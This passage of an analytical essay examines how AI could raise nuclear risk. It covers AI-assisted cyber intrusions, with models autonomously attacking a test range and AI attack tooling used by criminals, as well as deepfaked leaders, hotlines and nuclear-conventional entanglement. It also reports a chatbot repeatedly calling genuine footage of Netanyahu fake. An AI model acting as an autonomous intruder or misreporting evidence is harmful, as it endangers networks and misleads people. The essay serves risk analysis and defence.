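Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends largely on how quickly fixes reach working machines. A published fix can temporarily help attackers by revealing the flaw it corrects. Anthropic hopes defenders will eventually gain a lasting advantage, while David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more at first because AI systems cannot yet reliably defend a network on their own. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems that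 had not been updated.

Owners therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but hurried repairs can break things. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology. In November 2026, for example, the National Security Agency's NSANet, which staff use to share classified information, was disrupted for three days after maintenance on PHP, a common programming language. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that "the patching that has gone on" had stopped some systems from restarting as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

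The NSA staggered arrivals at its headquarters and closed the campus to most employees on the first evening. Officials insisted that no cyberattack was involved, and one source said that classified national security work continued unimpeded. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown in mid-November whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance.

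The NSA also generates the codes that authenticate the president's nuclear orders. No public report suggests that the outage affected them, but the outage does show how a repair can have the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. If a warning display went blank after an update during a crisis, its operators would have to work out whether the update or an enemy had caused it. Managers of nuclear systems therefore have good reason to test every patch first and install it in a quiet period, even though the flaw it fixes can still be exploited in the meantime.

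### From ordinary software to nuclear command

Nearly all this evidence concerns operating systems, browsers and office networks. It would show that AI endangers nuclear command only if nuclear systems ran similar software, attackers could reach them, the effects were reliable enough to be useful, and defenders reacted too slowly. Public evidence supports some of these premises better than others.

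The NSA outage shows that a highly classified network can depend on the same programming language as ordinary websites. Newer nuclear equipment also contains more commercial parts than the equipment it replaces. The similarity to ordinary software is much more doubtful for launch controls that were custom-built decades ago and whose designs are secret.

AI models may not need a familiar target, though. In the Zero Energy test they formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But the range ran Windows, which is documented in great detail, and the models could probe it freely. An attacker who wanted to experiment on a launch control system would need a copy of it or a connection to it. The premise has good support for offices, contractors and some newer equipment, but is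 conjecture for older launch systems.

The models in AISI's test started with a connection to the network they attacked, and AI does not create such a connection where none exists. The attacks that the FBI describes hit organisations with internet-facing applications, cloud services and links to suppliers, and its advice is mainly for them. Suppliers are the most likely route into isolated military systems. In one case from the FBI's November alert, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. These were attempts, not successful break-ins, but few human teams could target so many organisations at once.

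Nobody has published evidence that AI has helped an intruder reach launch controls or the more exposed warning systems. Public evidence shows that attackers can reach the companies and offices around nuclear forces, but whether AI makes it easier to get from there into nuclear command is conjecture.

*Reliable effects.* Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but a failed run would have had no consequences. Someone trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to succeed at a chosen moment, probably against several systems at once, without a rehearsal. For illustration, if an attacker had to exploit five systems together and each exploit had an independent 90% chance of working, all five would work only about 59% of the time. If AI made exploits so easy to produce that the attacker had two independent ones for each system, the chance of getting into all five would rise to about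 95%.

In practice the attacker could not know that the figure was 90%, or that the exploits were independent. The owner might also have patched one of the flaws the day before. AI may make exploits easier to write, but it may also shorten their useful life by speeding up patching. There is no public evidence that AI can give an attacker the confidence a disarming strike would require.

Other purposes require much less reliability. An intruder who wanted to alarm a government would not need to disable anything, and a failed exploit might be enough if it were detected. A spy whom the defenders caught could cause the same alarm unintentionally. Doubts about the reliability of AI-made exploits are therefore a strong reason against a deliberate first strike that relies on them, but they give little reason to worry less about inadvertent nuclear use.

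Chismon's judgement supports the premise that defenders are slower, at least for now and in civilian networks. The slow maintenance schedules of nuclear missiles suggest that the problem could be worse there. But nobody was watching Zero Energy, and the tools now in use are noisy, so they should be easier to notice on a small, closely guarded network with little unusual traffic. Defenders of such a network can also spend months before a crisis using AI to search their own code for flaws. Outsiders do not know how much of this they do, so any claim that nuclear defenders are fast or slow is conjecture. The Pentagon inspector general's audit of NC3 cyber security could settle part of the question, if the office publishes its findings.

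The inference that AI could help attackers break in is therefore much stronger for the networks around nuclear command than for the systems that carry warnings and orders. An AI-assisted break-in is plausible at a contractor, a weapons laboratory's office network or a power company that serves a missile base. It could not launch a missile, but a nervous government might still read it as preparation for a more serious attack.

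### More intruders, and harder ones to identify

A growing number of people could cause such a break-in. In its November alert, the FBI said that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Its developer withdrew the original in October 2026, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 control panels for it on the open internet.

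The models behind these tools are also spreading. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI's evaluations up to February 2026 found a smaller gap. Even with a gap of 6 to 10 months, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy could be available in 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

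Wider access makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. A sophisticated, persistent intrusion used to suggest that a state was behind it, because few others could afford the staff. That inference is weaker when a long operation costs a few hundred dollars of computing. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so traces of it do little to identify the attacker. The FBI did not name a culprit in its December warning. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 espionage campaign with confidence, perhaps partly because the attackers were using a model that it ran and could monitor. No company would have such usage records for a model running on the attacker's own computer.

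People suspected the wrong attacker in cyber intrusions long before AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The officials had time to learn this, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

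A group that wanted two nuclear-armed states to fight could try to cause the same confusion deliberately, by breaking into one state's networks and making the other look responsible. AI would help with the break-in and perhaps with imitating the other state's habits. It would help much less with faking the further signs of an imminent attack that governments look for, such as troop movements, missile preparations and intercepted messages. Without these, an intrusion would be weak evidence of an attack. The deception would be most convincing during a real confrontation, when both sides' forces were already moving.

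## Forged messages from leaders and doubt about real ones

A break-in at a military network would look more like the start of a war if a forged video of the rival's president announcing mobilisation appeared the same evening. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, point out that nearly any party to a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's political and military leaders. The damage depends largely on how the forgery reaches its audience, because each channel has its own checks.

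| Where the forgery enters | What stands in its way | What it could change if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| An order to one's own nuclear forces | Codes that crews compare with sealed ones | Nothing, unless the forger also has the codes and the channel |
| A call to an official or adviser | Staff who screen callers, and the official's knowledge of the person | The advice a leader gets, or what an enemy learns |
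| A message between heads of state | A call back through embassies, or the equipment of a hotline | What one leader thinks the other is about to do |
| A public broadcast | The station's own security, and a quick denial | Public order, soldiers' morale and how foreign governments read events |
| Posts and imagery that analysts collect | Comparison with satellites, intercepts and other sources | The background against which officials judge a warning |

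American launch crews act only on coded messages, so a deepfake alone cannot trigger a launch. But it could mislead the president into giving a genuine order.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes where a forgery might enter the American warning process. When sensors detect a possible attack, officials try to verify it with classified and unclassified sources. These might include satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers and political appointees then choose what to pass up the chain and how to present it.

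### Impostors on the line

In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed Senator Ben Cardin, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and arranged a video call. The caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). But Cardin grew suspicious when the man asked about the coming American election and pressed him on long-range missiles. Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* recounts that Cardin and his staff hung up and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

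In June 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, on the messaging app Signal. At least two received voice messages. The State Department warned its diplomats on 3 July, about two weeks after the attempts began, and officials said nobody had been fooled. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said the impostor was trying to get Rubio's counterparts to share information.

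Information alone can be valuable to an impersonator in a crisis. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and many people at first suspected Russia. That night President Andrzej Duda took a call from a man he believed to be Emmanuel Macron. He told the caller that he did not blame Russia, did not want a war with it, and was not considering invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. The caller was one of two Russian pranksters whom many believe to have links with Russia's security services. According to RTÉ's *Polish President duped by Macron impersonator over missile explosion*, the recording runs for seven and a half minutes. Duda's office said he ended the call after realising from the way the man talked that something was wrong.

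The false Macron had a thick Russian accent, and nothing in RTÉ's account suggests that he used AI. The call got through because Duda was speaking to one leader after another that night and his staff connected one more. Several other hoaxes that people now cite as warnings about deepfakes also appear not to have used AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that works on crisis communications, mentions a 2020 call by the same pair, in which a prankster posed to Duda as the UN secretary-general. In 2022 several European mayors held video calls with a false mayor of Kyiv, and German journalists later concluded that the pranksters had probably re-cut footage of a real interview.

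The most serious case dates from 28 November 2008, when a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai. He ignored Zardari's conciliatory tone and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against those behind the attack. The normal procedure was to take down the caller's number, check with the foreign ministry and the Indian embassy, and ring back. Zardari's staff did none of this because of the tension, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

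Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that they might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The alarm lasted nearly 24 hours. It began to subside after Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night and learned that he had not made the call. The impostor had also tried to reach Rice, but American screening stopped him.

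Dawn reported a year later that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Karachi prison, who had used a mobile phone in his cell. The only technical clue Zardari's staff had, a Delhi number on the caller display, was misleading.

How far the call deceived Pakistan's leaders is open to dispute. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee called it "worrying that a neighbouring state might even consider acting" on a hoax, and suggested that some Pakistanis were using the hoax to distract attention from the Mumbai attack. Still, the armed patrols and the night of calls to Washington are hard to explain unless someone in Islamabad took the threat seriously. One unverified call, made when the threat was plausible, was enough to change the military posture of a nuclear-armed state, though Dawn mentions no step involving nuclear weapons.

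None of this required AI, and calling back would have exposed a perfect imitation as easily as a poor one. But AI allows more people to impersonate someone convincingly. A prisoner with no talent for accents could now sound like Mukherjee in any language and keep the conversation going if Zardari asked an awkward question.

### Broadcasts, posts and pictures

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not match the neck well, and the voice was too deep. Zelensky denied it in a genuine video the same day, and social media companies began removing the forgery within hours. Ukraine's government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect a false surrender, and that warning probably helped more than the poor quality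 of the fake.

A forged address by Vladimir Putin in June 2023 was better timed, because the region it targeted was under shelling and some residents had already left. Several Russian radio stations near the border broadcast a voice like his saying that NATO-armed Ukrainian troops had invaded, that three regions were under martial law, and that he was ordering a general mobilisation. One of the stations, Radio Mir, said the broadcast lasted around 40 minutes, according to the German broadcaster DW. Local officials called it a deepfake, and the Kremlin blamed hackers. Its denial came hours after the broadcast, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

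Anyone in a foreign ministry who heard those 40 minutes would have had to consider whether Russia was preparing for war with NATO. They could have checked, because a general mobilisation needs trains, call-up papers and a published decree, and none appeared. Such a forgery is most dangerous in the first minutes, when even a real mobilisation would not yet have produced those signs.

Written fabrications can also deceive leaders. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister, whom it misidentified, threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. About a day later, Israel's defence ministry said the story was entirely false. Asif had only tweeted and had not given an order, and the two countries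 were not in a confrontation. But a senior minister in a nuclear-armed government had made a public nuclear threat without first calling to check the story.

False material spread widely in both India and Pakistan during their four-day conflict in May 2025. Much of it was old footage or clips from video games. In one deepfake, Pakistan's chief military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter aircraft. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets reported it before fact-checkers traced the footage to a 2024 press conference. They exposed it within days, but even that short a delay is long in a four-day conflict. No public evidence shows that the deepfake affected a military decision on either side. A false admission of losses might have made Indian commanders overconfident or pushed Pakistan's leaders to prove that they were not losing.

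A government can also spread false evidence in its own name. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike of his own. Russia was then trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro River. One photograph that Russia offered as proof came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency and was more than ten years old. Authenticating the caller would not have helped, since he really was the defence minister.

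Forged pictures would do more harm inside an intelligence service than on social media. Experts surveyed for a paper described by King's College London feared that deepfakes in classified data feeds could make leaders distrust their intelligence agencies' conclusions altogether. An intruder would first have to get into those feeds or pass false material to the sensors and sources that supply them. Open sources are much easier for an intruder to reach, so analysts usually give them less weight.

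### How well people and software detect forgeries

People are poor at spotting deepfakes by eye and ear. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies with about 86,000 participants. The participants classified material correctly 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The rate was 57% for video and 62% for audio.

Detection software does better, but less well than its developers' tests suggest. Chandra and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse than on older academic test sets. The best commercial detector was right about 78% of the time on video, while the researchers estimated about 90% for trained forensic analysts. Generators have improved since, so these figures may overstate how well detectors work now. Some familiar clues have largely disappeared; the best generators seldom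 produce extra fingers any more, according to a French news agency story carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

Even a good deepfake detector can flag more real messages than forged ones if forgeries are rare. Suppose a government checks 1,000 recordings of foreign leaders, ten of them forged, with software that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. It would flag nine forgeries and 99 genuine recordings, so an analyst who trusted every flag would throw out eleven genuine recordings for each forgery.

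Nobody in the cases above relied on a detector. Cardin noticed odd questions, Rice phoned the man who had supposedly made the threat, and Zelensky and the Kremlin issued denials. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic*, argues that institutions can provide a better backstop against deepfakes than digital tools. A procedure that requires a call back works however convincing the forgery is. But these cases include only forgeries that somebody exposed, so they would omit any false call that an official believed and never found out about.

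Governments can also make genuine messages easier to verify by signing them digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced for a particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Better deepfakes would not make signatures easier to forge, but someone who stole the key could sign fake messages. A missing signature is only weak evidence that a message is fake, because a leader in a bunker may have had no way to add one.

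### When the message is real

Once people expect forgeries, they start to doubt genuine recordings, and anyone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the second effect the "liar's dividend".

Both forged messages and doubts about real ones appeared in March 2026, during the United States and Israel's war against Iran. On 11 March a video circulated that seemed to show Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, lying injured on rubble. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact noted that it was probably AI-made, since two of the rescue workers merged into each other and another vanished. The next day Netanyahu gave his first press briefing of the war. Social media users shared a still in which his hand appeared to have six fingers, and claimed that he was dead and the briefing was a deepfake. One post making this claim drew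 nearly five million views.

Forensic researchers quickly explained that light on Netanyahu's palm had produced the extra finger, but few people noticed. He then released a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, but that did not settle the matter either. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, the chatbot Grok told users that the six fingers were "a classic AI artifact" and kept calling new footage fake. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the affair showed that the risk "cuts both ways" (Citizen Lab, *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video*, 2026).

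No foreign government is known to have believed that Netanyahu was dead, and his allies could call his office to check. The people he failed to convince were members of the public, who had no such way to check. But Israel has nuclear weapons, so an adversary would want to quickly verify a rumour that an enemy strike had killed Israel's leader, and Iran had no direct line to Israel to ask.

Denials can also fail because officials make ordinary mistakes. When American diplomats in Delhi tried to establish whether Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari in 2008, a senior Indian official told them on 1 December that he had. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, but she did not correct herself until 3 December, so for two days one of the most authoritative sources available mistakenly supported the hoax. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*,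 which draws on leaked American cables, reports the ambassador's guess that the official had assumed the conversation took place because Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points in case Zardari rang.

The hardest message to handle would be a genuine offer to stand down. Suppose two nuclear-armed states have been fighting for a week, damage has cut the communication lines between them, and one leader posts a video offering to stop firing and return his missiles to their bases. If the other side accepts a forged offer, it may lower its guard just before an attack. An attacker might forge such a video for this purpose, so the recipients have good reason to be suspicious. But if they wrongly reject a genuine offer, the war goes on and may become nuclear.

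The Cuban missile crisis ended after Nikita Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow on 28 October 1962 that he would withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. He used the radio because a coded diplomatic message could take many hours to arrive. John F. Kennedy replied the same day, before he had received the official text. He had reason to believe the broadcast because the Soviet state controlled the station, the terms fitted what his brother had discussed privately with the Soviet ambassador the night before, and American aircraft could check whether crews were dismantling the missile sites.

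Only the first of those reasons has become weaker. Now that hackers have put a false Putin on the air, a voice on a state station is weaker evidence that a message is real. A leader could still match the terms of an offer to private talks that no forger would know about, and could still move missiles where satellites would see them, but these steps take preparation or time. Meanwhile, an unsure recipient could hold fire without standing down and ask for confirmation through a third country. This would be sensible whether the offer was real or false, unless the recipient believed that an attack was minutes away and that it would lose its weapons by waiting.

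Doubt about whether a recording is real can occasionally help. A leader who had made a reckless threat on camera could call it a deepfake, and a rival who wanted peace could pretend to believe him. But the same excuse would make it harder for either leader to issue a warning that the other took seriously.

### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) traces today's worries about hotlines to the lack of a reliable line in 1962. The link carried typed text, unlike the red telephone shown in films. Writing gave each side time to translate and consult, and avoided the risk of a leader misreading the other's tone of voice. The equipment at each end encrypts the messages, and operators test the link constantly. A message on the link almost certainly comes from the other government's terminal, but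 the recipient cannot see who is using it.

Other lines connect military officers, such as the one that the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations use routinely. On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that evening. False videos of the fighting were widespread online, but the ceasefire offer came through a channel that both officers already knew and trusted.

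Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, a report for IST, describes four ways a hotline can fail. In the first, the line works but the two sides have no shared rules for interpreting messages. His example is the line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to avoid clashes. By his account, Russia began using it to make vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Russia then warned American troops to leave a position, misread their refusal, and went ahead with an attack that left dozens of Russians dead or wounded.

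That seems to be the battle near Khasham in February 2018. James Mattis, then the defence secretary, gave a different account, telling Congress that Russian commanders had said the attackers were not their people. In both accounts, officers on each side knew whom they were talking to, and dozens of men were still killed or wounded.

The second failure Steins describes is deliberate silence. China did not respond to American calls after its surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and a Chinese working paper supports better crisis communication only once broader security conditions improve. The two countries' defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, although Dumbacher writes that there is no hotline between Washington and Beijing. The link is of little use if one side may decline to answer it in a crisis.

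Steins proposes voluntary norms for both problems, which a neutral working group could draft, such as a promise to answer at any hour and to keep threats off the line. He also wants states to use their lines regularly and to tie them to events the other side can observe, for instance by announcing missile tests in advance. American and Russian risk reduction centres have long exchanged messages daily. These measures cost little money, but they depend on the goodwill that a crisis destroys, and some governments would worry about revealing military activity.

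The third failure is impersonation by AI. The fourth is physical or electronic attack, including an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that burns out circuits. Steins recommends guarding against attack with a hardened mesh network, in which many small relays and satellite links pass a message along whatever route survives. The network would be expensive, and a rival might see it as preparation for fighting a nuclear war.

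One proposal for preventing impersonation is to have each hotline device verify its user with a biometric scan. Iris scans rank highest in the proposal, with high security and a low risk of misuse. Voiceprints rank lowest, which makes sense because AI can copy voices so well. The leaders could also agree in advance on short coded messages, such as "No launch detected", so that nobody has to interpret a hurried sentence.

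Eye or fingerprint scans would protect a hotline against an outsider who had got hold of a device. They would do less against the government at the other end, which controls the scanner and could tamper with it. Leaders may also refuse to give a rival the data needed to check their scans. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that participants at the institute's February 2026 workshop in Geneva preferred to attach cryptographic proof to a message at every stage of its journey. This would show that the message came from the right device and that nobody had changed it on the way. It would not show who was using the device, so a careful designer would want scans as well.

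In an exercise at the same workshop, diplomats, policy experts and technologists led four fictional nuclear-armed states through a crisis. It began with damage to undersea cables, and further failures followed. Players became less and less able to tell deliberate deception from technical breakdown, so they could not decide whether to respond with diplomacy or force. Some tried communicating through social media and public addresses instead, but the others did not know whether to believe them. Intermediaries could vouch for a message but took too long.

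These are preliminary findings from one exercise, and IST has its own remedy to promote. Its CATALINK project is a blueprint for giving each nuclear-armed leader a text device that connects to a permanent mesh network meant to survive a war. The exercise supports the modest point that a public video is a poor substitute for a hotline. The Nautilus Institute, which studies nuclear risks in Asia, adds a reason to build hotlines that survive the first strike. Leaders may need to talk after a nuclear weapon has gone off, when stopping quickly could still save most of the people at risk.

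### Whether deepfakes raise the risk of nuclear war

Dumbacher's argument starts with the American president, who sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them. Since he can order a nuclear strike alone and may have only minutes to decide, she writes, a forgery that deceived him even briefly could lead to disaster. A false video might lead him to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese exercises for an assault on an American ally. It could also build public support for a war, which would narrow his choices before any warning of an attack arrived.

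Herb Lin, whom Drollette quotes, adds that forgeries, even unconvincing ones, can overload analysts and shorten the time leaders have to think if there are enough of them.

Sceptics can reply that governments do not act on unverified video, and the record mostly supports them. None of the known deepfakes of leaders led a state to use force, and officials or the supposed speakers exposed most of them within hours. An American president who saw a video of incoming missiles would also hear from warning officers whose satellites showed nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions by people. It mainly responds to fears that machines will launch weapons or persuade leaders to do so. Dumbacher could accept that people will make the decision and keep her argument, because a forgery can mislead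 the people deciding.

The failure by Zardari's staff is the stronger evidence against the sceptics. They had a sound procedure but dropped it because the situation was tense, which is when they needed it. Their mistake led to armed patrols but did not come close to causing war, and the Americans' screening worked against the same caller during the same crisis. An unverified message can therefore lead a government to deploy forces, and whether it does seems to depend on the discipline of the few people on duty at the time.

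A forgery also need not persuade anyone by itself. The danger is that it will arrive alongside an ambiguous sensor reading and make the worse interpretation seem natural. A deepfake probably could not create a nuclear crisis from nothing, as sceptics argue, but Dumbacher is probably right that it could make an existing one worse, although nobody can yet say by how much.

She proposes that agencies tell policymakers when AI has generated or altered material, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already does with its own AI-made reports. She also suggests requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or to allow intelligence officers a set time to validate the information behind it. She argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed because enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. That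 argument applies less well to a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy.

She also wants participants in emergency conference calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. This rule would exclude a forged declaration of war, but if applied strictly, it would also exclude a real peace offer that came by video and had not yet been verified. Officials would need a way to keep such a message pending, and someone assigned to verify it, while the call continued.

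## When nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems

A state can make a nuclear-armed rival fear a nuclear attack without deceiving it. If the state destroys a satellite that serves both conventional forces and nuclear warning, the damage is real, but the rival has to guess why the state did it. Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces can involve shared sites and roles as well as systems.

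*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces. Some weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that accepts both. Some forces share a base, as when submarines with and without nuclear weapons use the same port. Some equipment for command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I), the wider set of military networks that includes NC3, serves both kinds of force. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also help missile defences intercept conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space.

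The three researchers also include the growing ability of conventional weapons to threaten nuclear forces and their C3I. This vulnerability is separate from sharing, and a state can fix one without fixing the other. If it moves its nuclear messages to a dedicated satellite, they no longer share a system with conventional forces, but an enemy can still shoot the satellite down with a conventional weapon.

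Shared C3I is probably the most dangerous form of intermingling. In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a paper written to support a study for STRATCOM, Bahney and Péczeli point out that the major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. If an enemy bombed a mixed Russian air base and destroyed some nuclear bombers, Moscow would probably understand that a base full of conventional aircraft was a conventional target. But the loss of a warning satellite affects the whole nuclear force. Such a satellite is also a tempting target early in a crisis, because an attack on it need not kill anyone, the attacker may be able to reverse the effects, and the public may never find out.

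### Four trends and the incidental attack

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, gave the fullest account of how this could lead to nuclear war. James Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He restated the trends behind the danger the next year, in *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019):

- Anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional missiles and cyber weapons pose a growing threat to C3I.
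- The United States relies more and more on C3I that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Russia and China probably do too, though they disclose less.
- Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups. One of two radio networks for reaching missile submarines has closed, for example, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*.
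- All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's C3I.

Together these trends make what Acton calls an "incidental attack" more likely. In such an attack, one side strikes shared C3I with conventional weapons to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, but also weakens the enemy's nuclear command. Any nuclear use that followed would be inadvertent.

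The trend towards sharing has partly reversed since Acton described it. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, found that between 2017 and 2019 the US Air Force decided to put much of its nuclear and conventional communications on separate satellites. They attribute this mainly to procurement reform and bureaucratic politics, not to a plan to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Sharing also often began without much thought about that risk. For example, the Soviet Union put nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases because it was cheaper and easier to administer.

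Wilson and Rumbaugh's study does not cover the missile-warning satellites. These have been used to warn of both nuclear and conventional missile attacks since the 1991 Gulf War, when they detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles. There are few of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted five dedicated satellites in high orbit and sensors aboard two others, and a sixth dedicated satellite was launched in 2022. The Space Force is designing ten more for medium orbit, according to a news digest from The Aerospace Corporation. These would make the loss of any one satellite less serious.

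### One attack on the warning satellites

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at air bases in Europe, and American defences stop many of them, partly because the warning satellites report each launch. Russia has no plan to use nuclear weapons, but it disables several of the satellites so that more of its conventional missiles will get through.

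The same satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States minutes before ground radars could. Without them, the president would have much less time to decide, and the warning would come from only one kind of sensor instead of the usual two.

US officials might conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike on American territory and wanted to blind the defences first. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "From our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

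The less likely officials think a conventional motive is, the more the attack should alarm them. Suppose, for illustration, that before the attack they put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2% and were certain that Russia would blind the satellites before one. If they also thought there was a 20% chance that Russia would do so just to help its conventional missiles, the attack should raise their estimate of a nuclear strike to about 9%. If the conventional motive barely occurred to them and they put that chance at 2%, their estimate should rise to about 51%. Acton therefore thinks that simply teaching officials about incidental attacks before a war would help.

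Escalation could follow even if Washington guessed Russia's motive correctly. American strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. These plans depend on C3I to find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. As satellites failed, commanders might fear that the plans would no longer work if the war turned nuclear a week later, and that they had to act while the plans were still effective. Acton calls this period the damage-limitation window.

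Acton later added a preface to say that the United States could not disarm Russia or China, now or in the foreseeable future, after some readers took him to mean that it could. He argued that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because they did not understand how badly it would work. This mechanism is therefore more speculative than misinterpreted warning, since it requires leaders to take risks for an option that, by Acton's own account, is nearly worthless.

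His other mechanism is crisis instability, by which he means the pressure on a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike. It applies poorly to the Russian attack, because Washington does not currently expect that anyone could disarm it. It would apply much better if the United States disabled Russian warning satellites so that its own conventional hypersonic gliders could arrive unseen. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of these gliders, which ground radars would largely miss.

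Russian leaders have long feared that the United States might destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), three Russian experts wrote that losing its early-warning satellites might lead Moscow to start preparing its ICBMs for launch. They thought that under standard procedures it would probably not fire until ground radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed the radars.

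That second condition offers limited reassurance, because the United States might destroy the radars to protect its own satellites. The radars also track satellites, so Russia could use them to aim anti-satellite weapons. An American campaign with two purely conventional aims could therefore remove both of the sensors that would show Moscow that no nuclear missiles were coming.

China has been less exposed to this danger because it has not relied on launching quickly. But Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a launch-under-attack posture, and Bahney and Péczeli describe the change as already in progress. The more China depends on warning to save its missiles, the more an attack on its warning systems will alarm it.

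Acton does not expect nuclear weapons to be the first response in any of these cases. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), his summary of the argument, describes steps he considers more likely. Washington might threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued, or strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. Moscow or Beijing might disperse mobile missiles to protect them. Each step could look to the other side like preparation for nuclear war, even though the state taking it would consider it defensive.

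Tong Zhao and Li Bin report in *Entanglement* that some Chinese experts favour destroying American early-warning satellites in a conventional war to help Chinese missiles reach regional targets. Advocates of anti-satellite attacks tend to see the resulting confusion as a tactical advantage. Zhao and Li warn that a confused United States might mistake a Chinese exercise for preparation to use nuclear weapons, and strike first.

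### What is different about a cyber operation

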